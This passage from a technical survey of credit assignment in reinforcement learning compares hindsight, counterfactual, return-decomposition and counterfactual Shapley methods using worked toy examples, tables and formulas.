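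The second task began with a choice between a good and a bad ending, followed by states that looked the same whichever the agent had chosen. Standard training that bootstrapped after three steps could not learn the task because the state it bootstrapped from no longer showed the choice. Training on complete returns worked until the researchers added random rewards along the way. The state version of HCA performed best with that noise, while the return version did no better than standard training because it had to learn how the noise affected the return. In the third task, a one-step choice between two noisy rewards, both versions beat standard training, but only the return version still did so when the agent couldn't see which state it had reached.

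### Where Hindsight Credit Assignment fails

The derivation of the return version assumes that every action could have led to every return the agent might get, which is a more basic problem than noise. The two-choice example breaks this assumption because x1 = 0 can never lead to success. The formula then gives x1 = 1 the correct average credit of 1/4, but gives x1 = 0 a credit of 0 instead of −1/4.

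This still favours the right action, but only by luck. Add 1 to every return, so that success pays 2 and failure pays 1. The best policy is the same as before, and so are the true advantages. Now consider the credit from the formula:

- For x1 = 0, the agent always fails. Two of the three failing episodes began this way, so h is 2/3, and the credit is (1 − 3/4) × 1 = +1/4.
- For x1 = 1, the agent succeeds half the time, for a credit of (1 − 1/2) × 2 = +1. It fails the other half, when h is 1/3 and the credit is (1 − 3/2) × 1 = −1/2. The average is +1/4.

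Even with a perfect classifier, both actions get the same credit, so the agent learns nothing about its first choice. If success pays 3 and failure pays 2, the wrong action gets more credit. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that the return version is biased in many environments of practical interest, even with the true hindsight probabilities.

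The state version is unbiased when its classifier is correct, but it can be very noisy. Suppose each sequence of actions leads to a different state, as it would if the state recorded everything the agent had done. The final state then reveals every past action, so h is 1 for each action taken, and even pointless actions appear essential. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this case a slightly simplified HCA is identical to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, which credits each action with the whole return that follows it.

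This happens in milder forms whenever the state is detailed. The pixels on a screen almost always differ a little depending on what the agent did earlier, so many actions appear to have contributed to reaching that exact image. This makes credit assignment worse, even though the policy benefits from the detail.

The classifier is also hard to train because its correct answers depend on the policy, which changes throughout training. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov et al., 2021) lists learning h from limited data as an open problem and proposes adding the policy's current preferences to the classifier's output. Meulemans and colleagues generalise this idea by giving the classifier those preferences as an extra input. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) replaces the classifier in the return version with a direct estimate of the ratio, to make training more stable.

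### A baseline that knows how lucky the agent was

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method, CCA, with a story. Alice joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. The basic policy-gradient rule makes everything Alice did more likely, because her team won and the value V before the game was based on an average teammate. Alice now knows how good Megan is, which she could not have known before the game. A win was likely anyway with such a teammate, so Alice should subtract a higher baseline from the return.

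CCA credits an action with

G − V(s, Φ)

where Φ is a summary of the rest of the episode, and V(s, Φ) is the expected return from s given that summary. There is one condition. In a given state, Φ must be statistically independent of the action. Megan's skill qualifies because Alice didn't affect it. The final score doesn't, since Alice's own play helped to determine it. If the condition holds, the method is unbiased, and the average squared credit is never larger than with the ordinary baseline.

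The umbrella problem with a 50 percent chance of rain shows the effect. Let Φ be the weather. On a dry day the return is always 1, so V is 1. On a rainy day it is 1 with the umbrella and 0 without, so V is 1/2. The credits for the first choice are:

| Choice | Weather | Return | Return minus V(s) | Advantage | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Rain | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/2 |
| Take | Dry | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
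| Leave | Dry | 1 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Leave | Rain | 0 | −3/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

CCA assigns blame for leaving the umbrella only on the rainy day. The advantage cannot distinguish the two days because it averages over the weather. For each choice, averaging CCA's credits over the two kinds of weather still gives the advantage.

A designer can choose Φ by hand, but Mesnard and colleagues have the agent learn it. One network extracts Φ from the episode, and a second predicts the return from s and Φ. A third predicts the action from s and Φ, and the training loss penalizes the first network if this prediction is better than one based on the policy's probabilities alone. Training thus pushes Φ to contain as much information as possible about the return and none about the action.

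The first test of CCA was a one-step task in which the agent had to match a number between −10 and 10, and received a noisy reward along with feedback that mixed information about the noise and about its action. As the noise increased, ordinary policy-gradient training got much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. With very little noise, CCA did worse than it should have because some information about the action leaked into Φ. The baseline then included part of the reward produced by the action, so the action received too little credit. Weakening the penalty made this problem much worse. In the extreme case, V(s, Φ) equals the return, every credit is 0, and learning stops.

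A harder test, Key-to-Door, has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room for no reward, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In the high-variance version, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10 each, so the return varies far more with the value of the apples than with whether the agent opens the door. A standard agent that learned a policy and V together needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80 percent of the time. CCA learned this much faster, and it also beat both versions of HCA. When every apple was worth 1, the standard agent solved the task perfectly and CCA matched it, but both versions of HCA did poorly.

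In 2023 Mesnard and other researchers proposed a relative of CCA, quantile credit assignment. It measures luck by where the return falls among the returns that the same action might have produced. A return at the 90th percentile for the chosen action counts as 90th-percentile luck, and the agent compares the actions at that level. As Li and colleagues write the formula, the credit is

Q(s, x, τ) − Σ π(x′ | s) Q(s, x′, τ)

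where τ is the level of luck and Q(s, x, τ) is the return of action x at that level. The agent has to learn the whole distribution of returns for each action, where ordinary methods need only its average.

If the agent leaves the umbrella behind and gets wet, it is in the unlucky half, where taking the umbrella would have earned 1. The credit is then −1/2, as with CCA. But if the agent takes the umbrella, the return is 1 in any weather, so it doesn't show whether the agent was lucky. The formula treats this return as the top level, where both actions earn 1, and gives a credit of 0 even on a rainy day. Li and colleagues judge that the method credits the actions that matter when the distributions are exact, but they assess it on a task where chance adds the same random amount to the return whatever the agent does. They rate the version with learned distributions much lower.

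### Credit for a reward instead of a state

Meulemans and colleagues' own method, COCOA, keeps HCA's ratio but replaces the later state with a rewarding event, u. Its contribution coefficient is

w(s, x, u) = P(u | s, x) / P(u | s) − 1

The two probabilities are those of meeting u at some later time, with and without knowing that the agent took x. By Bayes' rule, w also equals h(x | s, u) / π(x | s) − 1, so the agent can again learn it by training a classifier to predict the action. The agent multiplies each later reward by its coefficient w, which is positive if the action made the event more likely, negative if it made it less likely, and 0 if it made no difference.

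For example, suppose an agent chooses between two coats that have no effect on its reward, and later gets a reward in a state that records which coat it wears. HCA gives the choice a credit of +1, because every episode that reaches that exact state began with that coat. COCOA, with the reward itself as the event, gives the choice a credit of 0, because rewards are equally common with either coat.

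The method is unbiased if the coefficients are correct and u contains everything needed to predict the reward. Any further detail in u adds noise. For a simplified case with one choice and one reward, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the noise is lowest when u is only the size of the reward, and grows as u includes more of the state, up to the level of REINFORCE.

They tested this on a one-dimensional Key-to-Door task, where the agent passed a long row of apples of varying worth between the key and the door. At a distance of 100 steps, and with exact coefficients computed from the rules of the task, COCOA solved it almost immediately, as fast as an agent with perfect Q values. Both versions of HCA did barely better than REINFORCE, because the state records whether the agent has the key and HCA therefore gives the key credit for every apple. COCOA's lead was clearest when all the methods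 had to learn their coefficients or values with neural networks, over 30 runs. A Q function has to predict the sum of all later rewards, including the apples, whereas COCOA only has to learn that the key doesn't affect the apple rewards. As the distance grew, COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable while that of the other methods fell.

Identifying events by the size of their reward can fail when different events give the same reward. When Meulemans and colleagues made one kind of apple worth exactly as much as the treasure behind the door, the classifier could not tell the two apart, and performance dropped noticeably. A variant that identifies events by features learned from a reward-prediction network still did well. When rewards are continuous and no two states give quite the same amount, the reward identifies the state, and COCOA has the same noise problem as HCA. The classifier also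 learns only from rewarding events that occur under the current policy, and these may be rare.

CCA learns a summary and a baseline, and COCOA learns a classifier that predicts the action from the reward that followed. Neither needs a learned forward or counterfactual model, although *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which gives credit only to a few selected steps, describes them as needing one. Meulemans and colleagues mention a forward model only as a possible extension.

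### Credit from changes in a predicted return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turn the problem into one of prediction. They train an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the return of a complete episode. The network makes a prediction g after every step, and the credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

creditₜ = g(steps 1 to t) − g(steps 1 to t − 1)

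The agent then trains on these credits as if they were rewards. If picking up a key raises the predicted return, the agent gets its reward when it picks up the key instead of later, when it opens the door.

In the two-choice example, a perfect network predicts 1/2 after x1 = 1 and 0 after x1 = 0. With a starting prediction of 0, the credits are 1/2 and 1/2 in the successful episode, and 1/2 and −1/2 in the episode with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Each episode's first credit includes the starting value of 1/4, and subtracting it makes the credits equal to the advantages.

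This is no accident. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the ideal credit for a step, averaged over any remaining randomness, is Q at that step minus Q at the previous one. After that redistribution, the agent expects no further reward from later steps, so it can estimate the value of an action by averaging the immediate credits. In the terms of Pan and Schölkopf's split between skill and luck, with no discounting and a reward only at the end, the ideal credit can be rewritten as

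Q(sₜ, xₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁) = Aₜ + Bₜ₋₁

A TD error with correct values is Aₜ + Bₜ, the skill of an action plus the luck of the transition that follows. RUDDER and TD learning give the same skill terms, but TD adds the luck of a transition to the action before it, while RUDDER adds it to the action after it. For example, if the agent has left its umbrella at home and a reliable forecast of rain arrives between two pointless choices, the expected return drops from 1/2 to 0. TD learning assigns the −1/2 to the choice just before the forecast, and RUDDER assigns it to the choice just after. This supports Li and colleagues' objection that RUDDER can't separate skill from luck, though the luck averages out over many episodes.

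RUDDER's practical weakness is that its network may give no credit to the actions that caused the reward. If the final state records everything relevant, as a Markov state should, the network can predict the return from that state alone and ignore the earlier steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To counter it, they make the network predict the return at every step and feed it the changes between successive steps. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, they report that RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo estimation and exponentially faster than TD(λ). It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, mostly those with delayed rewards.

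They also prove that moving reward around within an episode doesn't change which policies are best, as long as the total stays the same. This holds for bad redistributions as well as good ones. For example, *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a graph of explanations to move reward from an event back to the earlier events that explain it, and keeps the total unchanged. The best policies therefore stay the same, but this isn't evidence that the graph is right.

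Later work on return decomposition supports the same point. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one successor, IRCR, that gives every step an equal share of the return, the split that Minsky doubted. IRCR can still train an agent because steps that often occur in good episodes receive larger shares on average. Another successor, RRD, trains a network to assign a reward to each step, and fits the sum over a random selection of steps to the return. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that both did better than RUDDER. Equal shares can evidently be good enough for training even though they explain nothing about a single episode.

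Synthetic Returns, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts each reward instead of the whole return. It learns a contribution c for every state and fits

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) Σ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ)

where the sum runs over earlier states, b is the part of the reward that the current state predicts by itself, and g here is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The agent receives c(s) as an extra reward on reaching s. A sum cannot represent causes that work only together. If a door needs two keys and the agent finds each with probability 1/2, the best additive fit predicts a reward of 3/4 with both keys, 1/4 with one and −1/4 with none. Each key then gets a contribution of 1/2, even in an episode where the other key is missing and the door stays shut.

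### A causal graph for hidden rewards

RUDDER's network gives no reason for its predictions. Zhang and colleagues try to make the division interpretable with a method called Generative Return Decomposition, or GRD. They assume that every step earns a reward that the agent can't see, and that the agent sees only the total, R, at the end. The hidden reward depends on some of the numbers that describe the current state and action, and GRD learns which ones. It uses masks, lists of ones and zeros that switch each number on or off:

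r̂ₜ = g( mask ⊙ sₜ, mask ⊙ xₜ )

The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication, and states and actions have separate masks. Training minimizes (R − Σ γᵗ⁻¹ r̂ₜ)² plus a penalty for each mask entry left on. GRD also learns masks for which parts of the state and action influence which parts of the next state, and all the masks together form a causal graph. The policy's input is then only the parts of the state that affect the reward, directly or through later states.

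Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight simulated robot tasks, running each task five times. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, with a single reward at the end. GRD did better than RRD and IRCR on all eight tasks. It scored about 15,000 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative, and about 6,500 on the four-legged Ant, compared with 6,000 for the best alternative.

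Ant also makes it possible to check the learned graph, because 84 of the 111 numbers that describe its state are unused. The graph contained some false links among these numbers, but none from them to the reward. Adding noise to unused numbers left GRD's score unchanged but lowered the other methods' scores. In a plot, the hidden rewards that GRD inferred closely followed the true ones.

The result depends on how strongly the penalty favours a sparse graph. On Swimmer, the average score after a million steps was 159 without a penalty on links from the state to the reward, 262 with a small penalty, and 158 with a penalty ten times larger. Scores varied widely between runs. If the penalty is too large, GRD drops parts of the state that affect the reward.

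GRD solves a narrower problem than the other methods because it finds the step at which the agent earned a reward, not the earlier action that made the reward possible. In Key-to-Door, the hidden reward for picking up the key is 0 because the agent earns the reward at the door. Zhang and colleagues leave the job of crediting earlier actions to SAC, a standard training algorithm that bootstraps values as TD learning does. That suits robots that earn some reward at almost every step, but credit again propagates slowly when one early action matters much later.

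They prove that the hidden rewards and the graph can be recovered from data if no unseen factor influences several variables at once and the data satisfy faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Deterministic environments can violate faithfulness. In the two-choice example, the whole reward could come at the second step, or x1 = 1 could earn 1/2 and x2 could then add or subtract 1/2, which is RUDDER's division. Both give the correct total in every episode, so they cannot be distinguished from returns, however many are observed.

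### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Both CCA and COCOA have "counterfactual" in their names. Li and colleagues object that hindsight methods use the word to mean conditioning on later events, whereas a counterfactual in Pearl's sense requires replaying the recorded episode with a different action and the same noise.

The objection is correct for COCOA. Its coefficient compares how often a reward follows an action with how often it follows the policy's usual choices, and both probabilities are averages over fresh episodes. The coefficient therefore belongs on Pearl's second level, doing, as does the advantage. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their coefficients correspond to interventions, and that holding outside influences fixed would go a step further.

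HCA belongs with COCOA because conditioning on a return makes some values of the environment's noise more likely than others but doesn't hold the noise fixed. Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless write that their return-based factor expresses an action's impact with everything else unchanged, including the randomness of the environment. They also use "counterfactual" more loosely, for updating actions that the agent didn't take.

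Li and colleagues are too quick to group CCA with the other methods. Mesnard and colleagues use a structural causal model to define counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They prove that the expected return given s, x and Φ is a true counterfactual for someone who has observed only Φ, as long as Φ meets the independence condition and the model is faithful. How close CCA comes to a full replay therefore depends on how much of the relevant noise Φ captures. If Φ is empty, V(s, Φ) reduces to V(s).

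The difference can determine whether an action gets any credit. Suppose an agent packs either an umbrella or sunglasses, each with probability 1/2, and earns 1 if the item suits the weather, which is rainy half the time. One day the agent packs the umbrella and it rains. Each item succeeds half the time, so the umbrella's advantage is 0, and so are COCOA's coefficient and the credit from the return version of HCA. Quantile credit assignment also gives 0, because it treats success as good luck and assumes that the sunglasses would have succeeded with the same luck. But the sunglasses would have earned nothing in the rain. A replay in the same weather gives the umbrella a credit of +1/2, which is its reward of 1 minus the policy's average of 1/2. CCA gives the same credit if Φ is the weather.

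The advantage equals the result of a replay when the noise adds the same amount to the return whatever the agent does, because the noise cancels when one compares two actions. The two are also equal when nothing random happens after the action, as with the second choice in the two-choice example.

The first choice in that example is another matter, even though the environment is deterministic. From the point of view of x1, the agent's own later choice is a matter of chance, as Mesnard and colleagues note. These are the credits that each method gives to x1:

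| x1 | x2 | Return | Advantage | State HCA and COCOA | Return HCA | CCA, if Φ is x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 | +1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A replay that keeps x2 unchanged also gives the values in the last column. In the third episode, the second choice was right, so a replay shows that the agent missed the reward because it chose x1 = 0. State HCA and COCOA give no credit there because there was no reward to distribute. Instead, they assign negative credit to x1 = 0 in the first episode, where the agent didn't choose it.

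This matters little for training an agent, because state HCA, COCOA and CCA all give the same average update as the advantage if their learned parts are accurate. The choice between them affects how noisy the updates are. Explaining why a particular episode failed, however, requires the replay or a Φ that captures the random events that affected the outcome.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language-model agents, describes a method called C3 that credits a turn with the actual return minus an estimate of the return if a default had replaced that turn. The formula is counterfactual, but generally nobody reruns the episode. A language model predicts how it would have gone, so the credit may change with the choice of model or default. The survey also warns that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

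Even an exact replay of this kind changes only one action at a time, so the credits need not add up to the reward. In the two-choice example, CCA gives each correct choice 1/2, for a total of 1. If the task required ten correct choices instead, each choice in a successful episode would still get 1/2, because redrawing it alone would lose the reward half the time. The credits for a reward of 1 would then add up to 5.

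## How the counterfactual Shapley value assigns credit to actions

The counterfactual Shapley value is calculated by replaying a trajectory with every possible group of actions replaced, then dividing the total change in reward among the actions with Shapley's formula. Credits calculated by replacing only one action at a time need not add up to the reward. Lee and colleagues defined the counterfactual Shapley value in 2025 to explain single events of any kind. Li and colleagues applied it to the actions in a trajectory in a paper for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference.

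### The natural total effect

A Shapley calculation needs a worth for every coalition. Lee and colleagues use the natural total effect, or NTE. It is the observed outcome minus the outcome that would have followed if a set of variables C had taken values drawn from their usual distribution:

NTE(C) = Y(u) − E[ Y(u) with C set to C(u′) ]

Here u is the noise in the recorded event, and u′ is a fresh, independent sample of the noise. The variables in C take the values they would have under u′, while u still supplies the noise for everything outside C. Because u is unobserved, the calculation averages over all the values of u that fit the record.

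A coalition is therefore the set of variables that the calculation replaces. Defining it as the set the calculation keeps would give the same Shapley values, because a variable that joins the replaced set leaves the kept set, and every joining order has a reverse.

In the wet lawn example, suppose it rains on half of all days, the sprinkler independently runs on half of all days, and both happened today. Redrawing either one alone leaves the lawn wet, so each has an NTE of 0. If we redraw both, the lawn is dry with probability 1/4, so their joint NTE is 1/4. Whichever cause is added second contributes the whole 1/4, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/8.

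An earlier proposal, the do-Shapley value, is defined at the second of Pearl's levels, intervention. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) defines the worth of a coalition as the average outcome when an intervention fixes its variables at their recorded values. The paper proves that the do-Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies four axioms, one of which gives no credit to a causally irrelevant variable. But that axiom covers only variables that are irrelevant in general, so it doesn't rule out giving credit to a variable that matters in general but didn't affect the event at hand.

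Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a flu shot. The shot prevents the flu in 90 percent of people and never causes it. Another 9 percent would not catch the flu even without the shot, and 1 percent catch it with or without the shot. Alice gets the shot and still catches the flu. The interventional value of her shot is −0.81, because flu is much rarer among people who get the shot. Its counterfactual Shapley value is 0, because Alice fell ill despite the shot and so must belong to the 1 percent for whom it makes no difference.

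### Replaying an episode with some actions replaced

Li and colleagues treat the T actions of a trajectory as the players and the return G as the outcome. The worth of a coalition C is

f(C) = G − E[ G when the actions in C are replaced ]

The replacements come from a baseline policy, which can be a random policy, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's own policy, called a self-baseline. Li and colleagues use a self-baseline for training.

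Each replay starts in the recorded first state. At every step, a simulator follows these rules:

1. If the action is in C, draw a new action from the baseline policy.
2. If the action is not in C and the replay is on track, meaning that it is in the recorded state for that step, reuse the recorded action.
3. If the action is not in C and the replay is off track, draw an action from the agent's own policy.
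4. If both the state and the action match the recording, reuse the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, let the simulator draw new ones.

Suppose the outcome of each action in each state at each step is fixed in advance but unknown. The recording reveals only the outcomes along its own path. A replay must reuse a recorded outcome whenever it takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Elsewhere it draws new outcomes, and Li and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes give no information about the others.

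A replay can leave the recorded path and return to it. In a five-step example, Li and colleagues replace actions 2, 4 and 5. The first step matches the recording. The new second action takes the replay off the recorded path, so the simulator draws the third action from the agent's policy. That action happens to lead to the recorded fourth state. The fourth action is in the coalition, so the simulator still redraws it, and the replay leaves the recorded path again.

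### The two-choice example

In the two-choice example, the reward is 1 if both choices are 1, and the agent picks each at random. With a self-baseline, every replacement is therefore a coin toss. Take the successful episode, where x1 = 1 and x2 = 1:

- Replace x1 only. Half the time the new x1 is 1, so the replay stays on track, reuses x2 = 1 and earns 1. The other half it earns 0. The average is 1/2, so f = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.
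- Replace x2 only. The replay again earns 1 half the time, so f = 1/2.
- Replace both. The replay earns 1 a quarter of the time, so f = 3/4.

If x1 joins the coalition first, it adds 1/2. If it joins second, it adds 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. The average is 3/8, and by symmetry x2 also gets 3/8. The same calculation for all four episodes gives:

| x1 | x2 | Return | f, x1 replaced | f, x2 replaced | f, both replaced | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Sum |
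|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 1/8 | −3/8 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

The efficiency axiom guarantees that the credits in every row add up to the return minus 1/4, the average return when the policy resamples both actions. The two actions in the successful episode also get equal credit, whereas their advantages are 1/4 and 1/2.

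In the second row, x1 gets a credit of 1/8 even though the episode would still fail if x1 alone were redrawn. The credit comes from the order in which x2 is redrawn first. Once x2 is a coin toss, the replay earns 1/2 on average if it keeps x1 = 1, but only 1/4 if it redraws x1 too. So x1 gets credit for making success possible, even though the actual choice of x2 prevented it.

The last two rows are identical, although x2 happened to be the right choice in the third episode. A replay that changes x1 to 1 and keeps x2 = 1 would succeed, which is why x1 has a credit of −1/2 in the CCA column in the previous section. Li and colleagues' rule doesn't keep x2, because changing x1 puts the agent in a different state, and its choice in the recorded state is no evidence of what it would choose there.

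The do-Shapley value, by contrast, holds x2 at its recorded value whatever state the agent reaches. It matches the table for the first two episodes, but in the third it gives −3/8 to the first choice and +1/8 to the second, and in the fourth it gives −1/8 to each. The second choice in the third episode gets positive credit even though no reward was possible by then.

### Four criteria for causal credit

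Li and colleagues list four properties that causal credit should have, adapting the first three from Lee and colleagues:

- Admissibility: an action that could not have affected the outcome gets zero credit.
- Power: an action that did affect the outcome gets some credit, positive or negative.
- Normality: of two actions with the same effect, the one that the baseline policy was less likely to take gets more credit.
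- Effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They state that counterfactual Shapley values have all four properties. Admissibility follows directly from the null-player axiom, because an action adds nothing to any coalition if replacing it never changes the return.

But this guarantee depends on the structural model. Suppose the agent picks one of two actions that don't affect its reward, and a coin toss then decides whether it earns 1 or 0. Whenever a replay draws the other action, rule 4 tosses the coin again. The chosen action therefore gets a credit of +1/4 after a win and −1/4 after a loss. This doesn't formally violate admissibility, because under the independence assumption each action has its own coin.

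Normality reflects how people choose explanations. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen. If lightning has a probability of 1 percent and oxygen 99 percent, their counterfactual Shapley values are about 0.985 and 0.005. Both were necessary, but a redraw nearly always removes the lightning and rarely removes the oxygen. Similarly, if only one action earns a reward of 1, it gets 0.9 credit when the baseline policy takes it 10 percent of the time and 0.1 when the policy takes it 90 percent of the time.

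The formal effect-scaling criterion compares the same action in two environments, one of which makes the action's effect larger. If the reward for success in the two-choice example were 2, for instance, every credit would double. The criterion does not rank two actions within one episode.

Power is the criterion that fails. Suppose an agent makes a single decision among three actions that pay 0, 1 and 2, and the baseline is uniform. The agent takes the action that pays 1. Its credit is

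1 − (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 0

This action gets no credit because its gain over the worst action exactly offsets its loss against the best. Yet it is a cause by Li and colleagues' definition, since either of the other actions would have changed the return.

Their proof relies on two assumptions that fail because of such cancellation. The first is that if some replacement changes the outcome, then some coalition must have a nonzero average effect. The three-action example shows that this is false. The second is that a weighted sum containing a nonzero term cannot be zero. Lee and colleagues had already described a counterexample to the second assumption, in which a variable affects the outcome both directly and through a second variable. Suppose its direct effect is −1 and its indirect effect is +2. It adds +1 if it joins before the second variable and −1 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is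 0.

Lee and colleagues therefore claim only a weak form of power, which holds "almost surely" over the space of structural models. Exact cancellation is a coincidence that almost any small change would remove. If the best action paid 2.1 instead of 2, the credit would be about −0.03. This guarantee is less reassuring in reinforcement learning, where designers like round rewards and untrained policies are often close to uniform, because both can lead to exact cancellation. A credit of −0.03 would also mislead a reader nearly as much as 0.

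They also suggest fixing this by reporting the variance of the marginal contributions along with their average. In the three-action example, the contributions are +1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0, but their variance is 2/3, which shows that the choice mattered. This extended version satisfies the strong form of power. Li and colleagues claim the strong form even though they use only the plain average.

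One case in the two-choice example is more debatable. After x1 = 0, the second choice gets zero credit, but the formal definition still counts it as a cause because it would have mattered if x1 had been 1. Few people would want to credit the second choice here, so the definition seems wrong in this case.

### The baseline policy changes the answer

Credit depends on what the agent is compared with. These are the credits for the successful two-choice episode under four baseline policies:

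| Baseline policy | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices random | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Always 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| First choice always 1, second random | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct answers to different questions. The last row shows a drawback that self-baselines share with the advantage. If a trained agent always takes the same action in a given state, all credits are 0, so explaining what the agent did requires a different baseline.

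Li and colleagues use DoorKey, a small grid world, to show the effect of the baseline. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the task, lists two of its seven actions as unused. Li and colleagues computed credits in a 5 × 5 version with 400 states, for an optimal 13-step trajectory in which the agent picks up the key at step 3 and opens the door at step 8.

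With a uniform random baseline, the 13 actions received almost equal credit. The replays run for only as many steps as the recording, and the recorded route was the shortest, so an agent that wastes a single step misses the goal. If any replacement were certain to lose the reward, the first action replaced would account for the whole loss. Each action comes first in one thirteenth of the orders, so each would get a thirteenth of the credit. The actual credits declined somewhat after the door, because from there a random agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

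The second baseline was a navigator that takes the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls and never uses the key. Beyond the door, the navigator does exactly what the agent did, so the actions there got almost no credit. The credit went in equal parts to picking up the key, opening the door, and the steps in the first room that the navigator would not have taken.

Picking up the key earns no reward itself and its benefit comes five steps later, but with either baseline it got about as much credit as opening the door. The final steps to the goal got credit with one baseline and hardly any with the other. Which actions count as important here therefore depends on the baseline, and a credit is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

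### Estimating credit from a sample of coalitions

Exact calculation for an episode of T steps needs the worth of all 2^T coalitions, which is 8,192 for the 13 steps in DoorKey and about 10^30 for an episode of 100 steps. Each worth is also an average over random replays. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by reusing replays and sampling coalitions.

To reuse replays, they write the credit of action t as one sum over all coalitions:

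φₜ = Σ κₜ(C) f(C)

The weight κₜ(C) depends on whether action t is in C. With n = |C|, and "a choose b" for the number of ways to pick b things out of a,

- κₜ(C) = 1 / ( T · (T − 1 choose n − 1) ) if t is in C,
- κₜ(C) = −1 / ( T · (T − 1 choose n) ) if it is not.

Each f(C) appears in the sum for every action, with a different weight, so one replay can update all T credits. Sampling separately for each action would take T times as many replays.

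They then sample M coalitions instead of going through them all. If Q(C) is the probability of drawing C, the estimate is

φ̂ₜ = (1/M) Σ ( κₜ(C) / Q(C) ) · f(C)

where the sum runs over the sampled coalitions. Dividing by Q corrects for the fact that some coalitions come up more often than others.

The choice of Q matters a great deal for the noise. If all coalitions were equally likely, nearly every sample from a 100-step episode would replace about 50 actions. Coalitions of 1 or 99 actions would practically never come up, although the Shapley formula gives every size the same total weight. Li and colleagues instead draw the size first and then pick a coalition of that size at random. Their formula for the best probabilities simplifies to

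probability of size n ∝ 1 / √( n (T − n) ) for n < T, and 1/T for n = T

With T = 100, coalition sizes 1 and 99 are each about five times as likely as size 50. These probabilities are optimal only if one knows nothing about which coalitions have large effects, because the derivation puts the same upper bound on every coalition's effect.

In the successful two-choice episode, the formula makes each of the three non-empty coalitions equally likely. The estimate of x1's credit from one sample is 3/4 if the sample replaces x1, −3/4 if it replaces x2, and 9/8 if it replaces both. These average to the correct 3/8, but a single sample can give negative credit to a choice that was right. In practice the estimates are noisier, because one replay returns 0 or 1 instead of the average return.

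Li and colleagues reduce the noise further by pairing each coalition with its complement, the set of all other actions. Each action is in exactly one of the two, and its weights in them are equal and opposite, so anything the two effects share cancels out, as the 3/4 and −3/4 do in the two-choice example. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing also helps KernelSHAP, a popular estimator that finds Shapley values by regression. KernelSHAP also samples coalitions, but it always includes the empty and full ones (*shapr*, 2025).

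According to Li and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples needed for a given error does not grow with the length of the episode. But the credits themselves usually shrink as episodes get longer, so the same error matters more. If a hundred actions share a reward of 1 equally, each gets 0.01, and an error of 0.05 is five times that credit. According to the same analysis, the number of samples must grow with T² to keep the error in proportion to credits of size 1/T.

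The DoorKey credits were calculated from 4,096 sampled coalitions, half the number that exist, and the calculation was repeated 20 times. In training, usually only one coalition was sampled per episode. The training algorithm can average out the errors over many episodes, but somebody who wants to understand one episode needs the larger sample.

### Bootstrapping the replays

A replay's return also depends on everything that happens after the actions of interest. To reduce this noise, Li and colleagues use bootstrapping, as in TD learning. To compute the credit of action t, they keep the replay's rewards before step t and estimate the rest the way TD(λ) does. The estimate uses only real rewards at λ = 1, and one real reward followed by V at λ = 0.

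They give this bound on the bias:

| E[φ̂ₜ] − φₜ | ≤ ( 2γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ) ) · (largest error in V)

The bound is 0 if λ = 1 or if V is exact. Otherwise it is not very tight. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.66 times the largest error in V at λ = 0.95 and 1.98 times at λ = 0.

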